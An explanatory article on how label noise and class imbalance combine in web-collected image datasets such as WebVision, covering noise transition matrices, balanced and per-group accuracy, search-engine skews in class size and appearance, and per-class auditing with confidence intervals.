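# How label noise and long-tailed class sizes together lower rare-class accuracy in web-collected image datasets

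## Class imbalance, wrong labels and how accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that is trained on labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Labelling pictures by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers and companies often build the training set from the web instead. A script submits each class name to a search engine, downloads the results and keeps the search term as their label. Datasets built this way tend to have both class imbalance, where a few classes hold most of the images, and label noise, where many images have the wrong label. One example is WebVision, a collection of 2.4 million images from Google and Flickr.

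Label noise and class imbalance each have a large literature. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, and reviews 62 training methods for dealing with them. *Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why such methods are hard to combine with those for class imbalance. An image on which the network does badly may be a genuine picture of a rare class or a picture with a wrong label. Methods for class imbalance tend to give such an image more weight in training, while methods for label noise tend to give it less or drop it.

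### Training on the given labels

For each image $x$ the network computes one score per class, written $z_1(x)$ to $z_C(x)$ for $C$ classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the label the image carries, here $\tilde y$:

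$$\ell(x,\tilde y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_{\tilde y}(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k(x)}}$$

If the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, each based on a small random batch of images, to lower the average loss over the training set.

Class imbalance and wrong labels both affect training through the average loss. Every image counts equally in it, so if one class has nine-tenths of the images, the network can lower the average a good deal while doing poorly on the remaining tenth. The loss also uses only the given label. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "lynx" and the network correctly gives "lynx" a probability of 0.01, that image adds more than forty times as much to the average as a correctly labelled image whose label gets a probability of 0.9, and the next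 training step moves the network towards the wrong answer. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, J. and colleagues, 2026) points out that this push does not fade as the network's probability for the wrong label approaches zero. A large network has enough parameters to fit every wrong label. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fitted an entire training set whatever share of its labels was corrupt, and then did badly on new images.

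### Class sizes

In a long-tailed distribution, a few large classes, called head classes, hold most of the images, and many small ones, called tail classes, hold few each. No fixed number of images separates head from tail. The imbalance ratio, which some papers call the imbalance factor, is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of ImageNet with 115,800 images in 1,000 classes. Its largest class has 1,280 images and its smallest has 5, so its imbalance ratio is 256.

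When labels can be wrong, a class has two sizes. The true class size is the number of images that show the class, and the observed class size is the number that carry its label. Only the observed size can be counted without checking the images. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the imbalance ratio using the assigned labels, and therefore the observed sizes. This ratio can differ greatly from the ratio of true sizes, as a worked case below shows.

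### Kinds and rates of label error

The noise rate is the share of all training images whose label is wrong. A dataset of 1,000 images with 100 wrong labels has a noise rate of 10%, however those errors are spread over the classes. The class noise rate is the share of images with a given label that do not belong to that class. If 180 images carry the label "lynx" and 90 of them show something else, the class noise rate of "lynx" is 50%.

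Label errors are either closed-set or open-set. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a dataset of two classes, jasmine (the plant) and cat. A cat with the label "jasmine" is a closed-set error, because its true class is in the dataset. A zoo map or a cartoon character with the label "cat" is an open-set error, because it belongs to neither class. Relabeling can fix a closed-set error, but an open-set image has no correct class in the dataset, so it can only be removed or given little weight.

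Each wrong label is either a closed-set or an open-set error, so the total noise rate is the sum of the two error rates. The benchmark in *EvidentialMix* (2020) sets the total noise rate and the closed-set share of the errors separately. With a noise rate of 40% and a closed-set share of three-quarters, 30% of all images are closed-set errors and 10% are open-set errors.

### The transition matrix

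Researchers usually describe closed-set errors with a transition matrix, $T$, whose entry $T(i,j)$ is the chance that an image of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. Each row describes one true class and adds up to 1 (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*). The matrix need not be symmetric, since lynxes may be labeled as cats more often than cats are labeled as lynxes. If the true classes were known, one could compute $T(i,j)$ by dividing the number of images of true class $i$ that carry the label $j$ by the number of all images of true class $i$ (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*). In practice the true classes are unknown, so $T$ has to be estimated.

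Suppose a dataset has 900 images of cats and 100 of lynxes, and 10% of the images in each class have the other class's label. The diagonal entries of $T$ are then 0.9 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.1. This gives 810 cats labelled cat, 90 cats labelled lynx, 90 lynxes labelled lynx and 10 lynxes labelled cat.

| | Label "cat" | Label "lynx" | True class size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a cat | 810 | 90 | 900 |
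| Really a lynx | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Observed class size | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The noise rate is 10%, and the two classes go wrong equally often. Yet the class noise rate of "cat" is 10 out of 820, a little over 1%, and that of "lynx" is 90 out of 180, or 50%. The reason is simply that a tenth of a large class is a lot of images next to a small one. The observed sizes also understate the skew, with an imbalance ratio of about 4.6 where the true one is 9. In general, with $n_i$ for the true size of class $i$,

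$$\text{class noise rate of } j = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} n_i\,T(i,j)}{\sum_{i} n_i\,T(i,j)}.$$

The class noise rate therefore depends on both the matrix and the true class sizes. When classes are equal in size and errors are spread evenly, every class noise rate equals the noise rate.

Two patterns of $T$ are common in experiments. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. At a noise rate of 40% with ten classes, each diagonal entry is 0.6 and each of the other nine entries in the row is 0.4/9, or about 0.044. Under asymmetric noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others. In an example from Song and colleagues, a dog is more likely to be labeled "cat" than "fish".

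Papers measure symmetric noise differently. Some replace a label with a random one that may be the true label again, so replacing 40% of labels over ten classes makes only 36% of them wrong. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) excludes the true label when choosing a replacement, so its stated noise level is the exact noise rate.

Any such matrix only partly describes errors from the web. $T$ treats all images of a class alike, whereas an odd-looking lynx is presumably more likely to get a wrong label than a typical one, and Patrini and colleagues call class-by-class noise an approximation. In its usual form, $T$ also has no row for images from outside the class list, so it leaves out open-set errors. This is a serious gap for web images. Jiang and colleagues had people check more than 200,000 images from Google image search and found that the wrong ones came from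 an open vocabulary beyond the dataset's classes. These images also looked more like the correct ones than randomly mislabelled pictures do.

### Measuring accuracy class by class

Per-class accuracy is the share of one class's test images that the classifier puts in that class. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right, so classes with more test images count more toward it.

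Suppose a classifier trained on the cats and lynxes recognises 95% of cats and 20% of lynxes. On a test set with the same proportions as the true classes, 90% cats and 10% lynxes, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it is 57.5%. A program that answered "cat" to every picture would get 90% on the first test set, more than the classifier, and 50% on the second, the same as guessing at random.

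In this field, a balanced test set has correctly labelled images, with the same number in each class. Accuracy on it equals the average of the per-class accuracies. Akhtar and colleagues use the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates, or 100% minus this accuracy, and is 42.5% here. The labels must be correct because, if the test set had the same mistakes as the training set, a model that repeated them would be marked right.

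The choice of test set also changes which classifier is best. Suppose a dataset has nine cats for every lynx, and a blurry picture from it has a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a lynx. The best answer for overall accuracy on the skewed set is "cat". Akhtar and colleagues show that, for balanced accuracy, one should divide each chance by the class's share of the images and choose the class with the larger result. That gives 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.8 for cat and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for lynx, so the best answer becomes "lynx". If future pictures will also arrive nine to one and all mistakes are equally serious, 87.5% is the relevant figure. Balanced accuracy suits work in which the rare class matters as much as the common one, and Akhtar and colleagues name medical screening, fault recognition and ecological monitoring as examples.

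With a hundred or a thousand classes, a list of per-class accuracies is too long to read, and an average over all classes can hide low accuracy on the rare ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy for three groups: "many" for classes with more than 100 training images, "medium" for 20 to 100 and "few" for fewer than 20. Wei and colleagues use the same limits for long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, a standard 100-class dataset. The limits do not work for CIFAR-10, because at an imbalance ratio of 100 even the smallest class keeps 50 images and none would count as "few", so they group its ten classes by position instead.

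One of their experiments shows why it is useful to report accuracy by group, because two classifiers with nearly the same average accuracy performed quite differently across the groups. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and a noise rate of 50%, a network trained on the given labels reached 14.23% on the balanced test set. Its accuracy was 32.06% on the many group, 7.89% on the medium group and 0.04% on the few group, which is one test image in 2,500. Adding a re-weighting step that favours tail classes raised the average only to 14.76%, but accuracy on the many group fell to 23.77% and accuracy on the few group rose to 3.41%.

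Label noise can put a class in the wrong group, because the groups are based on image counts. A class with 15 correctly labeled images and 30 mislabeled ones belongs to the few group by its true size but to the medium group by its observed size.

### Image sets that recur in the research

According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Both datasets are balanced, so researchers make long-tailed versions by deleting training images following an exponential formula and leave the test images unchanged.

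*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, with 600 in each of 100 classes. Jiang and colleagues made a version with real web errors by replacing some of these images with wrongly labelled search results. They did this at ten noise rates from 0% to 80%, keeping the rate roughly the same in every class.

Food-101N contains about 310,000 photographs of 101 kinds of food, which Lee, He and colleagues (*CleanNet*, 2017) collected from Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor. An estimated 20% of the labels are wrong. According to Microsoft's *Food 101N* page, people checked the labels of 52,868 training images, about 523 per class, and the test images come from the older Food-101 dataset.

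## How web search skews a dataset toward a few categories and typical looks

When a script collects images by class name, the size of each class depends on the number of search terms used for it, the download limits and the number of pictures online. The site's ranking determines which pictures the script downloads, so the mix within each class is usually uneven too.

### WebVision, from class names to files

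To build WebVision, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017, *WebVision Database*) used the 1,000 classes of ILSVRC 2012, the hand-checked part of ImageNet on which most classification research relied at the time. This let them compare web images with checked images of the same classes. Each class is a synset, a group of words with the same meaning, and they searched for each word separately. When a word belonged to two classes, they added another word to distinguish them. "Crane", for example, became "crane bird" for one class and "crane truck" and "crane tower" for the other. The 1,000 classes produced 1,631 search terms.

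Li and colleagues searched for every term on both Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and Google Image Search. They took up to 2,000 images per term from Flickr and dropped any whose shorter side was under 500 pixels, which left 1.6 million. They took every image they could get from Google, usually 600 to 1,000 per term, and removing dead links left 1.1 million. They then set aside at least 200 images per class for people to check when building the validation and test sets, and removed the 5,000 training images that most resembled these. The final training set has 2,439,574 images, about 60% of them from Flickr.

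The classes in WebVision have between 300 and more than 10,000 images, an imbalance ratio of at least 33, while no class in ILSVRC 2012 has more than 1,300 images. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between WebVision classes to the number of search terms per class and the number of pictures available on Google and Flickr. The true class sizes are smaller than WebVision's counts, which include mislabeled images. People who checked a sample rejected about a third of it.

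The number of terms matters so much because each term could bring in at most 2,000 images from Flickr and about 1,000 from Google. A class with a single name could not grow much beyond 3,000 images, and a class with more than 10,000 must have had at least four names. The largest classes are therefore partly those for which the dictionary lists the most synonyms, and the number of synonyms has little to do with how common a thing is in the world or on the web.

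The number of available images affected Flickr results more than Google results. Li and colleagues would have had 3.26 million Flickr images if every term had reached the Flickr limit, but they kept about half that number because Flickr had too few images for some terms and some images were too small. Google returned a similar number of images for most terms, so its share of a class depended mainly on how many names the class had.

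Suppose Flickr supplies 8,000 images for a popular class with four names but has only 100 usable photos for a class with one name, a ratio of 80. If Google adds 800 images for each of the first class's names and 700 for the second class, the totals become 11,200 and 800, and the ratio falls to 14.

### Why equal querying does not give equal classes

Since the number of names per class causes part of the imbalance, one remedy is to set the same limit on images for every search term. OpenAI tried this for CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions instead of class labels. OpenAI gathered 400 million pairs using 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. It published few other details, so Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, rebuilt the procedure with public data and called the result MetaCLIP.

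Their list of queries combines about 87,000 synsets from the WordNet dictionary, 251,000 common words and 101,000 word pairs from English Wikipedia, and 61,000 titles of widely read Wikipedia articles. They searched for the text of each query in the captions of 1.6 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, rather than using a search engine. A caption matched 3.5 queries on average.

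Before any cap, matches were unevenly spread across queries. About 114,000 queries matched nothing, while about 16,000, or 3.2% of the list, had more than 20,000 matches each and together accounted for 94.5% of all matches. Many of the most frequently matched queries were words such as "of" and "photo", and "photo" alone had 54 million matches.

The cap removes most of that excess, but the result is still long-tailed because a cap cannot add images of things that few people photograph. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that MetaCLIP's queries average about 1,200 pairs each, far below the cap of 20,000. More than half have fewer than 50, including "gyromitra", a fungus, and "poke bonnet", a traditional hat. A query that reaches the cap therefore has more than 400 times as many pairs as the median query.

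Parashar and colleagues also point out that queries overlap. "Sneaker" and "running shoes" are separate entries on the list, so sports shoes can take up two allowances, much as a class with several names does in WebVision.

Pictures found with "keyboard" also often include a mouse and a computer, so these objects enter the dataset through queries other than their own. MetaCLIP's selection rule adds to this because it keeps a pair if any matching query selects it, and a query with fewer matches than the cap selects all of its pairs. For the caption "photo of a gyromitra", the query "photo" would select the pair with a probability of 20,000 in 54 million, or about 1 in 2,700, but "gyromitra" selects it for certain. The dataset therefore gains another caption containing "photo". The cap limits only how many pairs each query selects, so the number of images showing a given thing can be much higher.

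The name used to search for a class also affects how common the class appears. Parashar and colleagues counted how often the ImageNet classes appear in LAION-400M, another public set of image-caption pairs. They asked a language model for synonyms of each class name, searched the captions for all of them, and used a second language model to discard captions with a different meaning, such as "tiger shark" for the class "tiger". The counts followed a long-tailed distribution, and models trained on such pairs tend to be less accurate on the rarer classes. "ATM" was ten times as frequent as "cash machine", the name ImageNet uses, so searching only for "cash machine" would make the class look much rarer than it is.

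### Typical looks within a class

A search site returns only a small part of what it has indexed, so its ranking strongly influences what a class looks like in the dataset. *Towards Automatic Construction of Diverse, High-quality Image Dataset* (2017) notes that images from a single query tend to have limited variety. This may be partly because people prefer typical pictures. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which users rated image results more highly when the people in them fitted gender stereotypes. An engine that ranks by what users like would presumably move such pictures up.

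The typical look of an image also depends on the site it comes from. In WebVision, Li and colleagues observed from example images that Google results usually show the object clearly against a clean background, whereas Flickr photos have varied backgrounds and sometimes a small object. To test whether datasets with the same classes differ in ways that matter to a classifier, they trained AlexNet, an early neural network for images, once on WebVision and once on ILSVRC 2012, and measured how often the right class was among its five highest scores.

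The network trained on ILSVRC 2012 reached 79.77% on ILSVRC's validation images and 74.64% on WebVision's. The network trained on WebVision reached 77.90% on WebVision's validation images and 70.36% on ILSVRC's. Label noise in WebVision may account for some of the second drop, as Li and colleagues suggest. It cannot easily explain the first, because people had checked both the training and validation labels in that case. Differences between the images are the more likely cause.

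### Audits of image search

Images of people are convenient for measuring how far search results depart from reality because they can be compared with census figures. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) collected 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories such as "doctor" and "banker", using both the plain category names and gendered versions such as "female doctor" and "male doctor". Human coders then judged the gender and age group of the faces.

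Women looked younger than men in both kinds of search, by 0.37 of an age bracket (such as 25–34 or 35–54) for the plain terms and 0.29 for the gendered ones. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. In sales, women were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, but men looked older in Google's images. A "salesperson" class built from these results would link being older with being male, unlike real sales staff.

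Gleason and colleagues studied the image results for searches people really make, not only for a researcher's list of occupations. With the consent of 643 US residents, they used a browser extension to record image searches in late 2020 and collected 54,070 different queries. Removing searches for named people, searches that already specified gender or race, and others unsuited to the study left 1,481 open-ended queries about people. In August 2022 they ran the full set of queries on Google and Bing from Boston, and paid workers labelled the faces in the top 15 results for 220 of the open-ended ones.

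Women and men appeared in nearly equal numbers, but age and skin tone were much less evenly distributed. On both engines, 81–87% of images showed someone who looked 40 or younger. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest, 63–69% of Google images and 67–72% of Bing images scored 3 or lower. The workers agreed closely on gender and age but only moderately on skin tone, so the skin tone result is less certain. The study was also limited to participants and a server in the United States.

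Language and location can change search results considerably. In *Invisible in Search?*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) searched Google for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" in local languages from 35 locations, using a virtual private network and a clean browser. They labelled the 4,381 results with image-recognition software. About 76% of the images showed people in the context of the atrocity, for example in a camp or during deportation. This share was close to 100% for Italian searches from Italy and under 50% for searches in Serbian and Hebrew. All images returned for Hebrew searches from Israel showed people, compared with fewer than 60% for Sweden or Croatia.

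The share of women, however, was about 40% overall and varied little between countries. Makhortykh and colleagues found that neither the number of memorial sites nor the level of gender equality in a country explained the results. A collector who adds a language can expect different pictures but cannot easily predict how they will differ. The findings are limited because the researchers did not check which images showed victims and which showed, for example, politicians at a commemoration.

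Image search can skew a class toward a stereotype or away from it. *Online images amplify gender bias* compared 2,986 social categories and found stronger gender associations in Google Images than in the text of Google News. But *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* found that 64% of the eye doctors in search images were men, compared with 73% in the US profession. Anyone who needs a class to match reality therefore has to measure the skew.

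### Attribute imbalance

Attributes are properties of an image other than its class, such as gender, skin tone and background. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, argue that attributes also have long-tailed distributions, even when every class has the same number of images. They call the combined problem of class and attribute imbalance generalized long-tailed classification.

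Their argument starts from what a classifier learns. Let $z_c$ stand for the features that define a class, such as the wheels of a vehicle, and $z_a$ for attributes, such as a field in the background. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of class $k$ as

$$p(Y=k\mid z_c,z_a)=\frac{p(z_c\mid Y=k)}{p(z_c)}\cdot\frac{p(z_a\mid Y=k,z_c)}{p(z_a\mid z_c)}\cdot p(Y=k).$$

The last factor is the class's share of the images, so it reflects class imbalance. The middle factor is an attribute's frequency in the class divided by its frequency among all images with the same class features. Suppose 60% of tractor pictures show a field, but only 20% of all pictures of wheeled vehicles do. The middle factor for "tractor" is then 3, so a field in the background triples the probability of "tractor" for anything with wheels. The network may therefore label a harvester in a field as a tractor. If only 2%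 of tractor pictures show a city street, against 20% for wheeled vehicles in general, the factor is 0.1 and the network will probably miss a tractor on a street. Equal class sizes make the last factor the same for every class but don't change the middle one.

Tang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They made one long-tailed training set of 113,000 images, with class sizes from 570 down to 4, and another with 114 images in each of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet has no attribute labels, so they used a pretrained network to sort each class's images into six clusters by similarity. One test set kept the natural mix of clusters, and the other had ten images from every cluster of every class. The table gives their accuracies for standard training, classifier re-training (which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images per class) and RandAugment (which randomly distorts the training images).

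| Class sizes in training | Attribute clusters in the test set | Plain training | Classifier re-training | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed | Natural mix | 42.5% | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Long-tailed | Equal | 34.8% | 37.6% | 38.2% |
| Equal | Equal | 41.7% | 41.6% | 46.3% |

In the last row all classes are the same size, but plain training still gave very uneven results within classes. Accuracy was 57% on images from the two most common clusters of each class, 40% on the middle two and 28% on the rarest two. Classifier re-training made no difference because it corrects for class size, which was already equal. RandAugment helped, probably because its distortions give the network more variety within each class.

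The clusters group images that the trained network treated as similar, which may not match attributes that a person would name. A second benchmark avoids this problem by using MSCOCO-Attribute, a set of photographed objects with 196 labelled attributes. With long-tailed classes in training, the accuracy of plain training fell from 72.3% to 63.8% when Tang and colleagues made the attribute distribution in the test set more even.

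Later work on the two benchmarks reached similar results. *Boosting Model Resilience via Implicit Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024) found that methods designed for class imbalance did poorly when only the attributes were uneven. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025), every method lost accuracy when the test set had balanced attributes as well as balanced classes. *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss* (2023) illustrates the cause with swans. If nearly all swans in the training set are white, the network learns to treat whiteness as evidence for "swan".

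Both benchmarks use images that people had already checked, so the results show the effect of attribute imbalance without label noise. Web images have both, which is a problem for the method Tang and colleagues propose. It assumes that the images on which the network is least confident have rare attributes, and it repeats those images until the least confident 20% of each class make up 80% of a second training sample. In a web dataset, many of the least confident images would have wrong labels, and the method would repeat those too. Tang and colleagues state that images without a valid label are outside the scope of their work.

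### What a collector can change

Both *Exploiting Web Images for Dataset Construction* (2016) and *Towards Automatic Construction of Diverse, High-quality Image Dataset* recommend query expansion, which means using several related queries per class instead of one. This gets around search engines' limit of about 1,000 images per query and makes the images more varied. Classes with more queries also end up with more images, as WebVision shows, so a collector should use the same number of queries for each class or limit the total number of images per class.

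Queries can also target a missing attribute. *REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for measuring bias in image datasets, suggests searching for the object together with a second term that tends to bring up the wanted kind of picture. Its evidence is example results from Flickr. It also warns that some combinations return nothing, and that two objects may appear together less often on a search site than in the dataset.

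The benefit of using several search engines depends on how different the sources are. Google and Flickr differ in the supply and style of their pictures, so combining them can narrow the gap in class sizes and vary the backgrounds. Gleason and colleagues found nearly the same distributions of gender, age and skin tone in images from Google and Bing, so adding Bing to Google would bring in more images of people with much the same skew.

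Mandal, Leavy and Little (2021), in *Dataset Diversity*, tested whether searching in other languages and regions gives more varied images. They searched for five occupations, including "CEO" and "nurse", in nine language-region pairs and took 20 faces per occupation from each pair. They then scored how different the images were, from 0 for identical to about 1 for unrelated. Faces from the same language and region averaged 0.9803, and faces from different ones averaged 0.9885, a small gain from a small sample. A mixed dataset from all nine regions scored 0.9895, lower than the 0.9940 for an existing set of faces from Flickr alone.

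*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended MetaCLIP to more than 300 languages, with a separate query list and cap for each. Languages differ greatly in how many captions they have, so a cap set for English would let the common queries in a smaller language crowd out its rare ones. Chuang and colleagues therefore chose each cap so that rare queries supplied about 6% of matches in every language. With a large model, adding the other languages raised accuracy on ImageNet from 80.5% to 81.3%. A smaller model trained on all the languages was less accurate on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart, so the extra variety helped only when the model had enough capacity to learn from it.

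**Caps.** Xu and colleagues trained the same model, for the same amount of training, on three sets of 400 million pairs. Accuracy on ImageNet, without any training on its labelled images, was 57.4% with random English pairs, 60.8% with pairs that matched the query list, and 65.5% when they also applied the cap. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) attributes MetaCLIP's more even mix of concepts than other image-caption datasets to the cap. The cap also removes many unhelpful captions such as "untitled photo", so the gain may not come from balance alone. These accuracies are averages over all classes and do not show how much the rare classes gained.

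For a dataset with class labels, the cap should apply to each class, since a class with several names can otherwise collect several times the limit. Limiting every WebVision class to 1,300 images, the maximum in ILSVRC 2012, would reduce its imbalance ratio from at least 33 to about 4.3. Two experiments that Li and colleagues ran to study the quantity and quality of web images suggest how this would affect accuracy. When they kept a random half of every class, about 1.22 million images with the original imbalance, AlexNet reached 52.22% on the balanced WebVision validation set. When they drew 1.28 million images with the class sizes of ILSVRC 2012, it reached 55.11%. The second set was slightly larger and included duplicates wherever WebVision had too few images for a class. The full dataset of 2.44 million images gave 57.03%, less than two points more than the second set, which had about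 half as many images.

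## Finding wrong labels and true class sizes in a collected dataset

A cap evens out the number of images per label, but the number of correct images can still differ greatly between classes because web search returns wrong images for some classes far more often than for others.

### How web search mislabels images

Some wrong labels come from ambiguous search terms. When a term named two WebVision classes, such as "crane" (the bird and the machine), Li and colleagues added a second word to it. This doesn't help when a term's other meanings are outside the class list. For example, the noisiest class in the dataset has the names "lighter", "light", "igniter" and "ignitor", and the search for "light" probably brought in images of lamps and sunsets.

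Other errors come from the text around a picture. *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao et al., 2015) introduced Clothing1M, a dataset of more than a million images from shopping websites. Keywords in the seller's text determined each image's label, which was one of 14 classes such as "hoodie" and "windbreaker". Some wrong labels were near misses, as when sellers listed hoodies as windbreakers or jackets. Others were unrelated to the picture, either because the text did not match the photo or because the text was converted to the wrong label. Near misses were much more likely for some images than for others. For two clear photos of T-shirts, the paper's model estimated a 91% and an 82% chance that the label was correct. For two T-shirts that looked like chiffon tops, it estimated 24% and 31%.

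Searches also return products, drawings and diagrams related to the class. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (Krause, Sapp and colleagues, 2015) collected 9.8 million Google images for about 26,000 kinds of bird, butterfly, moth, aircraft and dog. The results included maps of a bird's habitat and a T-shirt with the silhouette of a dog. The researchers checked 1,000 images from each set of categories by hand. The butterfly and moth set had the highest share of images outside the general category, with 34.2% showing neither a butterfly nor a moth. Some images also appeared in the results for several species that had similar names or lived in the same places.

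Search results may also get worse further down the list, once the engine runs out of relevant pictures. The VGG-Face collectors worked on that assumption. They downloaded more than 2,000 images per celebrity and treated the first 50 as correct examples for training a filter, according to *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018). A direct test would compare the share of correct images near the top and the bottom of the same list.

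Krause and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They found that the share of off-topic images fell moderately as the average number of images per category rose. They explain that a search engine can return better images when it has more relevant ones to choose from. However, they compared whole sets of categories, such as birds and butterflies, so the difference may have another cause.

### The WebVision audit

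Li and colleagues drew 200 random images from each of WebVision's 1,000 categories and put them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Three workers judged whether each image's label was correct, and the image passed if at least two of them said yes. About 66% of the images passed, about 20% got no yes votes, and the remaining 14% or so got one.

The cleanest category was "tractor", with 199 correct images out of 200, and the worst was "lighter", with 24, so their class noise rates are about 0.5% and 88%. The workers checked more images in categories with fewer than 100 correct ones, and Li and colleagues used 100 correct images per category for the validation and test sets.

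The audit took the same number of images from every category, so the 34% failure rate is an average over categories, which is not quite the same as WebVision's noise rate. If one category has 10,000 images with 10% wrong and another has 300 with 50% wrong, the category average is 30%, but only about 11% of the combined images are wrong.

Papers also count doubtful images differently. *When Noisy Labels Meet Long Tail Dilemmas* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) puts the mislabelled share of WebVision at about 20%, which matches the share of images that got no yes votes.

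### Estimates for other datasets

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | Keywords in sellers' text | 38% |
| Food-101N | Web search for 101 kinds of food | 20% |
| Animal-10N | People who sorted web images | 8% |

The first two figures come from Lee and colleagues.

The 8% figure for Animal-10N reflects how often trained people confuse similar animals, rather than how often a search engine returns the wrong thing. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) reports that the dataset's makers collected 6,000 images for each of ten animals from Bing and Google. The animals form five easily confused pairs, such as cat and lynx or wolf and coyote. After an hour of training, fifteen students labelled 4,000 images each, so each image was labelled once, and the makers removed irrelevant pictures. The classes are also nearly equal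 in size.

### Auditing a dataset class by class

An auditor has to sample each class separately to estimate how many images in a particular tail class are correctly labelled, because these overall figures don't show it. Suppose one class has 10,000 labelled images and another has 300. A random sample of 100 images from the two together would include about three from the small class, which is too few to be useful. The auditor could check 50 images from each class instead with the same effort.

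The sample should also be random within each class, because the first images downloaded may be better than the last. Recording the search term behind each image helps, since a single bad term can cause most of a class's errors and the collector can then drop that term. The collector should remove duplicates first. Wang and colleagues found many duplicates among the correctly labelled images of MegaFace, a set of faces from Flickr.

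People who check images also make mistakes, and how often depends on the task. Wang and colleagues asked volunteers to find a given celebrity in new pictures, using three reference photos, and compared three methods. Volunteers who drew a box around the person's face found more than 90% of the right faces, with a false positive rate under 10%. Answering yes or no to one face at a time was faster, at over 1,000 answers an hour compared with 180 to 300 boxes, but it was the least accurate method when false positives had to be rare. Wang and colleagues think the task was so easy that volunteers became careless, especially in long sessions.

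Annotators who audit class labels usually answer yes-or-no questions, as they did for WebVision, so the audit needs some protection against careless answers. Krause and colleagues took the majority vote of three annotators. They also showed annotators correct and incorrect examples and secretly mixed in images with known answers, which improved accuracy considerably.

Judges should be able to answer "doubtful". Wang and colleagues counted doubtful images as correct to get a lower bound on the noise and as wrong to get an upper bound. If 30 of 50 images from a class are correct, 8 are doubtful and 12 are wrong, the sample's noise rate is between 24% and 40%.

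Noting whether each wrong image shows another class in the dataset is also useful, because relabelling can fix only these closed-set errors. Asking for the exact class is harder, and Lee and colleagues warn that choosing from many classes is slow and unlikely to give accurate answers.

**Putting an interval on the result.** If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ checked images is correct, an approximate 95% interval for the whole class is

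$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 30 correct out of 50, $\hat p$ is 60% and the interval is plus or minus about 14 points, or 46% to 74%. Checking four times as many images halves the width. The formula works badly when nearly all or nearly none of the images are correct, and for "tractor" its upper end would be above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

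The interval is 97.2% to 99.9% for "tractor" and 8.2% to 17.2% for "lighter". Both intervals account for sampling error but not for the judges' mistakes.

The number of usable images in a class is its observed size multiplied by its share of correct images. If the class of 10,000 images is as clean as "tractor" (99.5% correct) and the class of 300 is as noisy as "lighter" (12% correct), they have 9,950 and 36 usable images, respectively. The larger class then has about 276 times as many usable images as the smaller one, although it has only 33 times as many labels.

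The estimate for the small class is the least reliable. If the 12% came from 6 correct images out of 50, the Wilson interval would run from about 6% to 24%. The class could then have anywhere from 17 to 71 usable images, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 140 to 590. Checking all 300 images would be better, and would take about 20 minutes at the speed Wang and colleagues measured for yes-or-no checks.

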